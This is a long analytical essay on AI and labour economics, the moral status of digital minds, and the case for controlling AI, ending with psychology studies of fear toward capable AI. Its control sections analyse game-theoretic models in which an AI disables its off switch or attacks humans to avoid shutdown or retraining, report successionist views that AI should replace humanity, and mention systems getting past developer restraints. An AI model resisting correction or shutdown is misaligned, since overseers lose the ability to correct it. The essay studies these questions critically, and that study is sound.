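In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest limiting the copying of digital minds. They hold that beings with equal moral status may need different rules about reproduction if one kind can multiply much faster. A universal basic income would require such rules in the short run, and so would elections, since a rich candidate could otherwise pay to create voters.

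### Comparative advantage and the price of energy

When people fear that a better worker will leave them with nothing to do, economists' standard reply is the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain by specialising and trading, even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that there are two goods, A and B.

| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up for each B |
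|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The AI is better at making both A and B, but it gives up 10 A for each B it makes. If they trade each B for 5 A, the person earns 5 A an hour instead of 1, and the AI gives up 5 A for each B instead of 10. Suppose also that running the AI takes energy worth 2 A an hour and that a person needs half as much energy. The person then spends 1 A an hour on energy and has 4 A left.

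If the owners can copy the AI, each will want more copies, because a copy makes 100 A an hour and costs 2 A to run. If the supply of energy is fixed, they bid against one another until the energy for one copy costs 100 A an hour, which is all the copy earns. By then AIs are making both goods, and B sells for 10 A, which is what it costs an AI to make one. The person's pay has doubled from 5 A to 10 A an hour, but the energy for half a copy now costs 50 A an hour.

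A person still gains from trade, because they would earn only 1 A an hour by making A themselves. But the 10 A an hour they earn by trading is no longer enough to live on, because it buys only a tenth of the energy that a copy uses. Owning energy would solve the problem. Someone who owned enough to run one copy could use half of it and sell the rest for 50 A an hour without working.

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo explains why the AIs don't leave B to people. If people made all of something essential, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and eventually it would be worth using AIs to make more of it.

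Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and labour becomes scarcer. Once AIs can do the same work, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Landowners might then turn farmland over to computers until food cost more than a person could earn.

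The example's weak point is that it assumes a fixed supply of energy. People can build more power stations, and AIs could help. How much this matters depends on how the whole economy works, which economists have modelled in several ways.

### What the wage models assume

The total paid in wages is output multiplied by labour's share of it. The economist Philip Trammell notes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that, in nearly every model, full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share, so wages could rise or fall. He compares several simple economies in which machines can produce everything. In the table, K is the quantity of machines and L is the quantity of human labour, which stays at 1. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output.

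| Assumption | Output | Wage when K = 100 | Wage when K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and machines still help each other a little | (√K + √L)² | 11 | 101 |
| Machines replace people perfectly, and nothing else is scarce | K + L | 1 | 1 |
| Machines replace people perfectly, and something else is scarce | √(K + L) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Only the direction of change along each row matters, because output is measured differently in the three economies. In the first economy, people get richer even though their share of output falls to about 1%. In the last, the world becomes crowded with machines, and half of output goes to the owners of whatever is scarce.

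Trammell disputes the common view that nobody will pay workers a decent wage once a robot can do their jobs for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that the kilowatt-hour would then be very valuable, and that its owner's high income would not make the workers poorer. This is true as long as the workers do not have to buy the same electricity themselves, for example to heat their homes. Trammell accepts that scarce natural resources would lower wages, but he thinks the effect is weak near present conditions because these resources account for a small share of income today.

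Land can be added to a standard model, as Epoch AI does, to see how strong the effect might become. With exponents invented for this example,

Y = T × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × R^0.1

Here Y is output, T technology, L labour (human or artificial), K other capital such as factories and roads, and R land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^−0.1, or about one half. Technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss. If land's exponent were 0.3, and those of labour and capital added up to 0.7, the wage would fall to about an eighth of its original level.

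Whether technology can keep up is therefore crucial. Epoch AI expects that it may for many years but not forever, because growth of even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The article puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are the author's guesses, not results of the model.

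Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a more cheerful result about wages. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, meaning computing power, and that compute keeps growing. A worker is then worth the compute that she saves:

wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace her

So her wage stays above zero but stops rising with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that total compute might eventually reach 10^54. Even at 10^18 operations a second each, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10^26 of that total.

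He nevertheless proves that, under his assumptions, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, producing as much as they did before AGI. If markets arrange production efficiently, the move can't increase total output, so these workers must have been contributing at least that much outside the zone. Since competitive wages equal what workers contribute, they were earning at least their old pay.

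The proof holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the data centres for it. Restrepo answers that AI may expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it does not, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. He remarks that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But some people own land and others rent, and a tenant whose wages fall does not benefit from a higher total if the gains go to the landlord.

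His result also concerns total wages. An engineer whose skill was rare loses the premium for it once AI can do all of her tasks. Her pay changes gradually if compute is the limit, but it may drop suddenly if compute is plentiful and the limit is working out how to automate each task.

Several models from 2026 study economies that are not yet fully automated. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) assumes that if AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 2% more of it relative to labour. On that assumption, a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, while labour's share of output falls by about 1%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also shows how a smaller share can mean higher pay. For example, workers receive 60 if they get 60% of an output of 100, but 65 if they get 50% of 130. The paper estimates that more automation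 would now raise average wages in this way, though wages in some sectors could fall and inequality would grow.

In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make workers more productive, and wages rise along with computer performance. Later the machines mostly replace workers, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices do, so an early rise in wages offers little reassurance.

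Income from labour need not vanish even when automation is nearly complete. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income as depending on the product of two terms, one for the tasks still left to people and one for how productive their surroundings are. If the first term fell to a tenth of its size while the second grew twentyfold, labour income would double.

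Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. The direction of technical change matters because owners might stop investing in tools for people. If a factory with no workers becomes far more profitable than one with workers, capital will move to it, and wages can fall even when no natural resource is scarce.

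In these models, human wages are most at risk if AI can replace people almost perfectly and the supply of something both need cannot grow. We cannot determine from the mathematics alone how soon, if ever, those conditions might hold.

### Abundance, human work and property

AI may make manufactured goods cheap, but *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows why the price of land could still go up. This challenges the common optimistic reply that AI will make everything so cheap that wages won't matter. For example, households might spend £600 a month on goods that AIs produce and £400 on rent for a fixed supply of homes. If the goods halve in price and households buy the same amount, they have £300 a month left over to outbid one another for homes, and rents rise to £700. If they buy three times as many goods instead, they spend £900 on them and rents fall to £100. Cheaper goods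 therefore lower rents only if households spend more on those goods in total.

The same savings could pay for competition over energy connections or computer chips. This example holds total spending power fixed, but an AI economy could grow enormously. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that get far more well-being from them and 0.01% to humans. If the economy became a million times larger, the human share would be 100 times what humanity has now. A compromise would then seem to require little sacrifice, though they think the hard part is making it last.

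Another reply is that some customers will always want a human to do the work. People may keep paying to hear a human violinist even after machines can play better, and Epoch AI lists such preferences among the things that could keep wages up. Restrepo agrees that live performance and hospitality may remain human work, but he doubts that this preference would protect the jobs of therapists and doctors. He asks whether a parent would deny a sick child a much better diagnosis because it came from a machine.

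Human-only demand also needs customers with money. In the earlier example, a violinist has to earn 50 A an hour to pay for her energy. An audience of five could support her if each paid 10 A an hour, but people who live on wages of 10 A an hour are unlikely to buy tickets because they cannot afford their own energy. The money has to come from people who own something, or perhaps from AIs that enjoy her playing.

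Owning property is the most convincing answer to how humans could live well if wages fell to subsistence. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that he and Hanson nearly agreed that wages would fall that far for humans and robots alike, but that humans would still live well above subsistence because their income would not have to come from work. Hanson argues in Quillette that people would not need to own AIs as slaves to live this way, since owning other assets would be enough.

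But he also divides the world into AIs, those who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else, and puts almost everyone alive today in the last group. If AI took over the economy suddenly, he says, most humans might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Trammell thinks full automation might even reduce inequality, because governments could tax the owners of robots without discouraging anyone from working.

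So property would remove the conflict for people who own some or whose governments give them some, as long as others respect their ownership. A person with no assets has good reason to worry even if every AI obeys the law.

### Copied people and gifted newcomers

We can test whether origin itself matters here by keeping the scarcity but making the competitors human in origin. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines that people learn to copy human brains into computers before they learn to build AI from scratch. One of these copied people, or uploads, is a contract lawyer who agrees to further copies of herself as long as each would earn enough to find its life worth living. A copy might borrow the price of its own hardware. Even if only a few lawyers reason this way, the wage for contract law soon falls to near the lowest that any of them will accept. Many other lawyers lose their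 jobs although there are more lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same person.

Copies of an uploaded person would have the same effect on wages as copies of an AI, even though she had a human childhood and may be honest and kind. In another Econlib post, Caplan notes that Thomas Malthus's theory, in which population growth drives wages to subsistence, has failed for biological humans for centuries but would apply to minds that could be copied like software. Hanson nevertheless thinks total wealth would rise, so everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

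Suppose that gifted humans, who can't be copied, arrive overnight in the same number as existing workers, and that each can do the work of ten. Effective labour becomes eleven times as large. In the model with land, if the newcomers bring no capital, an existing worker's wage immediately falls by about 62%. If capital then also grows elevenfold, the wage recovers to about 21% below where it started, and new inventions could more than make up the difference. Trammell makes the same comparison in reverse when he says that introducing robots would be like increasing the human population.

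An existing worker could reasonably worry about this without thinking badly of any newcomer. But gifted humans can push wages down only so far, because their children take years to grow up and they can't keep working for less than it costs to keep a human alive. The lawyer's copies would have neither limit, and an AI may not either. Shulman and Bostrom think obsolete digital minds might also be unable to survive on machine wages, in which case the losers would not all be human.

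The features that matter are how fast a mind can multiply and what it needs to live on. Both depend mostly on the mind's substrate and on the law, and much less on whether the mind is artificial in origin. Artificial origin is good evidence of easy copying, because most AI systems are software, but an engineer who knows that a particular AI runs only on one irreplaceable machine has no reason to expect more copies of it.

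Shulman and Bostrom propose testing rules that treat digital minds differently by asking whether people would accept the same rules for themselves if they could reproduce as quickly. If humans could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit births or require parents to put up money before having each child. If people would accept such a rule for themselves, applying it to digital minds need not be prejudice. Because the rule depends on how quickly a mind can multiply, it would apply to the lawyer, who was born, but not to the AI that runs on a single irreplaceable machine.

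## Arguments and models about control

A limit on copying is one way to control an AI system. Developers and governments can also monitor a system, restrict its access to the outside world, retrain it or switch it off. Arguments about such measures often conflate three claims: that an agent nobody can correct is dangerous, that makers are entitled to control what they make, and that controlling an agent gives it a reason to fight. The third claim counts against control. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a father may have the right to read his teenager's diary even if doing so causes a serious conflict between them.

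### Leaving the switch alone

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. But if instrumental convergence holds, many machines would have a reason to interfere with their off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

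"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the plan is good for her.

Suppose that the AI system at the engineering firm wants to change the design of a foundation. The change is worth +10 to the partners with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. Going ahead without asking is worth

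0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it waits for a partner who never makes mistakes, she will allow the change when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

So the system should wait for her decision as long as e is below 0.4, and it does better by going ahead if she is wrong more often than that. The plan has a 0.4 chance of being bad, so this is also the system's chance of being wrong if it goes ahead. When gains and losses are the same size and the plan is more likely good than bad, the system should defer whenever the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

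Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with these aims never has a reason to disable the switch if the human always chooses what is best for her. If the robot has any real doubt about its plan, it strictly prefers to wait, because her decision tells it something it didn't know. For a human who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is then

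Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the chance that the human allows the plan rises as the plan gets better, and E[π′] is its expected value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track the plan's value. If lightning triggered the switch, the first term would be zero, and the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler, who should not have a big red off switch when riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

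A more capable system has less reason to defer. If its plan has a 95% chance of being good and the partner is wrong 10% of the time, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5. The partners lose nothing when the system goes ahead if it has judged its own reliability correctly. But if the plan really has only a 60% chance of being good, going ahead is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, so they lose 3 through the system's overconfidence. Designers can build in more doubt, but a system that doubts everything is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes this balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from extra doubt grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

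High stakes strengthen the case for asking. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Going ahead is worth −0.1 on average. Waiting for the partner's decision is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, where e is the probability that the partner judges the plan wrongly, so waiting has positive value even if the partner is wrong almost half the time.

The calculations are the same for a human employee, so the woman from the other city should ask the partner before changing the foundation in exactly the same cases as the AI system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human in their game to a company and the robot to an employee. Unlike the robot, though, an employee has interests of her own, which is why companies use wages and bonuses to influence her. The robot goes wrong only because nobody can specify in advance what it should do in every situation.

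The result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose instead that the AI system wants the new foundation for reasons of its own, so that going ahead is worth 10 to it whether or not the foundation is good for the partners. Waiting for a partner who never makes mistakes is worth only 6, because she will stop it 40% of the time. The system then has a reason to disable the switch, and its doubt about what the partners want makes no difference because it doesn't care what they want. Similarly, being unsure of an employer's wishes doesn't lead a human embezzler to ask permission.

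Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that even a well-meaning robot might temporarily disable the switch if it could learn about the human's wishes another way and then decide for itself. The game therefore gives some guidance on keeping a well-meaning agent correctable, but none on making an agent well-meaning.

An agent that nobody can correct would still be safe if it had good aims and good judgement. But outsiders can seldom be sure of either, and being able to correct the agent protects them if they have guessed wrong. This applies to people as well. Some countries make judges very hard to dismiss so that governments can't bully them, but judges still depend on other people to carry out their rulings.

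### Sutton's button

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, dislikes the idea of an off switch. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay in which he compares AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing, and complains that people assume we should want to control AIs.

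Most parents would be horrified by such a button, but they also have less need of one. A two-year-old can't do much damage, and her parents can carry her out of the shop. By the time she is too strong for that, they have known her for many years, and if they can't stop her, the police can. With a capable AI system, people might have neither those years to get to know it nor anyone nearby strong enough to stop it.

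Although "off" also suggests death, switching a system off may be more like putting it to sleep if developers save its state and can start it again. A mother whose armed son was on his way to hurt someone would probably be glad of a button that made him sleep for an hour. Sutton's comparison is strong, however, if the system is deleted for good and has the moral status of a person.

Besides appealing to parental kindness, Sutton told the essay's author that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He thought the end of humanity would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Larry Page has argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win.

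Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium in New York for people who think AI could be humanity's rightful successor. Many of them hold that it is wrong to suppress AIs, or even to align them with human values. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether humans should step aside if AI could carry the flame further. A researcher from a large AI company said the human spirit would live on because AIs had learned from human writing.

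Even by the successionists' own standard, this would be a good trade only if the successors were conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. If they weren't, consciousness would not be passed on. Vox also objects that value is always value to someone, much as Williams denied that there was a cosmic point of view. A successionist can reply that the AIs would be someone too. But parents don't have to die to make room for more gifted children, and it is hard to see why a whole species should.

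A further problem with Page's remark is that winning a conflict shows that a mind is powerful, but not that it is good. Faggella's symposium was about a "Worthy Successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy. People who want a worthy successor must be able to reject an unworthy one, so they have a reason to keep some control until they know which they have.

### The debt to a maker

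The idea at the other extreme is that an AI should obey the people who made it because it owes them its existence. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the monster offers to be docile to his maker, whom he calls his "natural lord and king", but only if Frankenstein gives him what a maker owes. Schwitzgebel and Garza quote the speech at the head of their paper.

Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. Someone builds a robot with a mind like a human's for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, he decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had, since it would never have existed without him. Some people similarly defend eating humanely raised beef on the grounds that the steer had a good life and the rancher would not have bred it except to kill it.

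Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether the argument holds for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until he is nine. The couple then decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him, and they kill him painlessly. They would not have had him if they had known they would have to pay until he was eighteen. That plainly does not excuse killing him, even if he owes them his existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza think creating a human-like AI would be about as serious a decision as having a child, so they hold that making such an AI increases what its makers owe it. They consider employment too weak a model for most such relationships and parenthood a closer one. They think someone who ran a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would have something like the obligations of a god.

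Parents' authority over their children doesn't come from having made them. Adoptive parents have the same authority, and an anonymous sperm donor has none. Parental authority ends when the child grows up, and it exists mainly for the child's benefit, so a company that controls an AI to protect its profits can't justify that control by comparing itself to a parent.

But a maker can have duties to other people. Someone who breeds a dangerous dog must keep it away from the neighbours' children, and so must anyone who buys it. The company may therefore have a duty to control its AI, but that duty comes from the danger rather than from having made it. The argument then depends again on whether the AI can do harm and whether others can stop it.

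### Shaping a mind and overriding one

Joe Carlsmith points out that shaping a mind before it exists is different from overriding one that already exists. A designer who chooses between a kind AI and a cruel one before making either frustrates nobody's wishes. Rewriting an AI's values when it wants to keep them looks more like brainwashing. If developers could set an AI's values before it had any, they could get much of the control they want without overriding anyone.

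Current training methods make this hard, because the mind comes into existence while it is being shaped. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates the problem with Emma, an imaginary emulation built in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company that makes her repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It makes her afraid whenever she has forbidden thoughts, until she stops having them. It also deletes many copies of her.

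Bradley and Saad argue that the company is liable to wrong Emma in ten ways: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Several of these seem hard to avoid. For example, a developer who wants to know how Emma would behave unobserved has to watch her without telling her.

The company might answer that Emma will happily endorse all of it in the end. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious instrument created with a joyful desire to dive into the sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad doubt that making such a being is innocent, and Emma's case is different because nobody knows how to give her the right values from the start. The company must change her values as it goes, and it can't get her consent to this process because the process is what produces her consent.

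The company also cannot defend its treatment of Emma by arguing that her life is good on the whole, just as a man who has won a colleague a large pay rise may not punch her in the nose. Nor can it easily argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise do the same thing first, because if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they each feared.

The most important defence of destroying Emma is safety. Bradley and Saad compare destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities might one day lead to a catastrophe. They accept that Emma may be much more dangerous than any ordinary person, but reply that her makers can hardly claim self-defence against a danger they knowingly created. This is a good reply to the company but a less convincing one to everyone else. A man who releases a tiger in a town may still have to shoot it, and the townspeople,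 who did not release it, may certainly defend themselves. The makers' guilt does show that they should have thought about this before they made her.

Bradley and Saad think the argument holds even if Emma probably has no moral interests. They think a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human being's is enough to require a justification, because she goes through many lifetimes of experience and the company makes many copies of her. They extend the argument to Antony, an imagined AI system of 2030 with cameras, a body and something like working memory. They conclude that companies should delay creating such systems until they have resolved these problems, but they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

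Emma is an emulation made from human brains, so her origin is partly human, but that did not help her. The same ten complaints would apply if a company did these things to a child.

### Payoffs that favour attack

Control might also make people less safe. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and AIs as two players who can either attack each other or hold off. The model's AIs are at least partly misaligned, can plan strategically and have roughly human-level power. Shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely counts as an attack by humans. Each side's payoff measures how far it achieves its goals.

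| | Humans attack | Humans hold off |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds off | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding off. If humans hold off, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

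The law helps set these payoffs. An AI is currently its owner's property, and a company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that resists will face the police and the government as well as the company, so it has a reason to regard all of them as opponents. The company gets the benefit of replacing the AI, but everyone shares the risk that it will retaliate.

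Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening such an AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. They also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose the law makes humans treat an obedient AI somewhat better, so that when they exploit it, it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then obeys, because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if humans stopped exploiting it, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

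The arrangement is also fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give an obedient AI more than 1,000 to stop it rebelling, which would leave them with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better by leaving the AI alone, and the AI would do better by attacking. The AI might not trust the promise anyway, since humans lose something each time they improve its treatment.

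Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their argument doesn't depend on AIs being conscious. Under such a contract, humans might give an AI computing time in return for a cancer drug. No court could enforce a promise between the two sides not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains, and an attack would destroy the future value of all of them.

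Adding invented numbers to the table shows how this might work. Suppose that trade is worth 100 a year to each side and has a 96% chance each year of continuing for another. The expected value of trade is 100 / (1 − 0.96) = 2,500, so lasting peace is now worth 5,500 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent ends the trade, so it is still worth only 5,000. Neither side now wants to be the only one to attack.

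Peace still depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If q is the chance that the other side will hold off, holding off is better when

5,500q > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which means that q > 2/3

If trade is worth 200 a year, the trust needed for peace falls from two thirds to one quarter. More trade makes peace easier in this version of the game but doesn't remove the fear of a first strike.

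A much stronger party may have no reason to keep the bargain, like the stronger of the two neighbours who met every week. Suppose the AI were certain to defeat humans and would lose nothing in doing so. It could then take all of the 6,000 that the two sides would have shared, which is more than the 5,500 it gets from peace and trade at 100 a year. Trade at 200 a year would make peace worth 8,000 to the AI and so protect humans, but only if they had that much to offer.

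Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that very powerful AIs may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from attacking them. They still expect humans to remain useful for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. But comparative advantage shows only that trading with people is better than leaving them idle, not that it is better than taking what they have. In the earlier example of the two goods, a person's work sold for 10 A an hour and the energy she needed cost 50 A, so an AI without scruples would rather have the energy than her work.

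The prospect of such an AI could undermine the bargain in advance. If humans expect an AI to become much stronger in five years and then stop keeping its contracts, they can count on only five years of trade and have a reason to attack while they still can. The AI may foresee this and attack first. Property rights might increase the danger by letting the AI buy the computers that give it the advantage over humans.

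The model has other weak points. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument, and they say that other games could describe the situation. They also treat all AIs as one player. Barnett would dispute this, but they think it may be accurate if the first such AI consists of many copies with the same goals. They considered the AI systems of their day too weak for such a contest because humans could switch them off, but some systems got past their developers' restraints in 2026.

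The AI in this model resists being switched off, whereas the robot in the off-switch game leaves the switch alone, because the two have different aims. When a human reaches for the switch, that is useful information to an AI that wants what she wants, but a threat to one that wants something else. Control therefore creates conflict mainly with agents whose aims already diverge from those of the people controlling them, and unfortunately those are also the agents people most need to control.

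### Who holds the switch

The off-switch game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to later work. In practice, it matters a great deal who holds the switch. Even if developers solved the control problem completely and produced a very capable AI that did whatever its owner wanted, the owner could be a careful hospital or a would-be dictator.

Rulers have always needed people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and any of those people may refuse. An unlawful order to 100 soldiers can fail because some of them won't carry it out, which wouldn't happen with 100 copies of a perfectly obedient program. At the end of Bradley and Saad's story, the company is preparing special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

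Vox reports that several of the rich technologists who have embraced successionism also want to escape the control of democratic governments by founding colonies in space or corporate cities on Earth. That is different from wanting to rule other people, but a small group with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer supporters to take power than a would-be ruler needs today.

This is a fear of human beings, since the aims that matter are the owner's and the AI supplies capability and opportunity. It is not prejudice against machines, because an obedient human army would frighten the same people for the same reason.

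Making an AI easier for its owner to correct reduces the danger from the AI's own aims, but increases what a bad owner can do with it. An AI that refused to help with a coup would be safer in one respect, but it would have to be able to disobey its owner, and it might be wrong about what counted as a coup. Splitting control between a company, a court and a regulator might help, as might letting outsiders see what the owner has asked for, and none of this requires settling whether the AI is a person.

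### A child, a designed person and an army

Replacing the AI in these arguments with something of human origin shows which of them depend on its being artificial.

| Argument | Gifted child | Genetically designed person | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can correct it, so it is dangerous | Rarely true | Rarely true | Often true |
| Its makers may control it | Only while she is young, and for her good | The same | The state may command it, within the law |
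| Controlling it gives it a reason to fight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its commander may misuse it | Barely | Only if there are many such people and they obey | Yes |

The argument about correction fits the gifted child worst, because her parents can correct her when she is young and the law can when she is an adult. Her abilities also develop slowly enough for people to get to know her. If she could copy herself and nobody could arrest her, the argument would apply to her as well.

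A genetically designed person has an origin rather like an AI's, because someone chose some of her traits before she existed. Hardly anyone would conclude that her designers had the right to kill her or own her labour. If they had designed her to enjoy serving them, most people would blame them and still think she had a right to leave. So the argument that making someone gives the maker a right to control them fails for her, and there seems to be no reason why it should succeed for an AI with the same moral status.

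The army is the closest comparison, although all its members were born and raised in the ordinary way. The Praetorian Guard existed to protect Roman emperors, but in AD 193 it murdered one and auctioned the throne. Its members had human aims and attachments, but nobody in the city was strong enough to stop them. Armies that obeyed terrible orders have done at least as much harm.

States have partly addressed both dangers. They give their soldiers pay and pensions, which is close to what Salib and Goldstein recommend for AIs. They also divide command, make officers answer to civilians and require soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders. These measures work partly because an army is made up of many people who have families outside it and do not all make the same decision. A government that replaced its soldiers with copies of one AI system would need another way to ensure that such orders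 are refused.

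## Experiments and surveys on how people judge capable humans and AI

The argument that fear of AI is prejudice starts from the claim that people do not fear one another merely for being more capable. Few people would doubt this about a gifted engineer, but psychologists can test it. They can also test whether people react to great ability in a machine as they do in a person.

### Tom and OmegaAI

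The fullest comparison is in Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which reports nine studies, all with plans publicly registered in advance. The paper gives a total of 3,895 participants, but the samples it lists add up to 3,913. Four pilot studies covered only AI. The other five, with 2,514 people from the UK, compared a man called Tom with an AI system called OmegaAI, and each participant read about only one of them.

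In Studies 1a and 2a, some participants read that experts had tested Tom's intelligence in many ways and found it extremely high, and others read that it was very low. The text for OmegaAI was almost the same. Participants had to assume that the experts were right, and then rated from 1 to 7 how dangerous and how trustworthy they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be. Each participant read about only one level of intelligence, so the researchers compared average ratings between groups.

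In Studies 1b, 2b and 3, the intelligence of Tom or OmegaAI starts very low and then rises suddenly. OmegaAI improves through a breakthrough in machine learning. Tom takes a newly invented pill and soon becomes "intelligent at a super-human level". In 1b and 2b, participants gave ratings before and after the change. In Study 3, they moved a slider between −50 and +50 to show how much they thought the breakthrough would reduce or increase each trait.

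The definition of intelligence also differs between the studies. In Studies 1a and 1b, it covers reasoning, understanding and learning. In Studies 2a, 2b and 3, it covers only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is almost the same as the definition of capability in the argument about AI.

### Conflicting answers about danger

The table shows how greater intelligence affected ratings of danger in each study.

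| Study | Design | Danger from Tom | Danger from OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | High or low | Lower | No effect |
| 1b | Sudden rise | Higher | Did not fall |
| 2a | High or low | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| 2b | Sudden rise, rated before and after | Higher (d = 0.29) | Slightly lower (d = −0.17) |
| 3 | Sudden rise, expected change | Higher (d = 0.20) | Higher (d = 0.46) |

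Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The fall for OmegaAI in Study 2b is very weak evidence that the breakthrough made a difference. Myers and Everett report a Bayes factor of 0.98, so the results were about as probable if it made no difference as if it made one. The rise in Study 3 is much better supported. It also looks larger for OmegaAI than for Tom, but the researchers did not test the difference between the two, only each one against zero. The pilot results were also mixed. Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in three studies and less dangerous in the fourth, where the AI had shown its intelligence through a breakthrough in vaccine research.

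A change in danger is different from a level of danger. In Study 2b, participants thought OmegaAI was more dangerous than Tom to begin with, by an estimated 1.35 points on the seven-point scale. The gap then narrowed by 0.92 points, which leaves

1.35 − 0.92 = 0.43

People still rated the brilliant AI as somewhat more dangerous than the brilliant man, even though brilliance had raised their fear only of the man. Participants in Study 2a also rated OmegaAI as more dangerous than Tom, but whether the intelligence was high or low made no significant difference. They seem to have reacted more to OmegaAI being an AI than to how intelligent it was.

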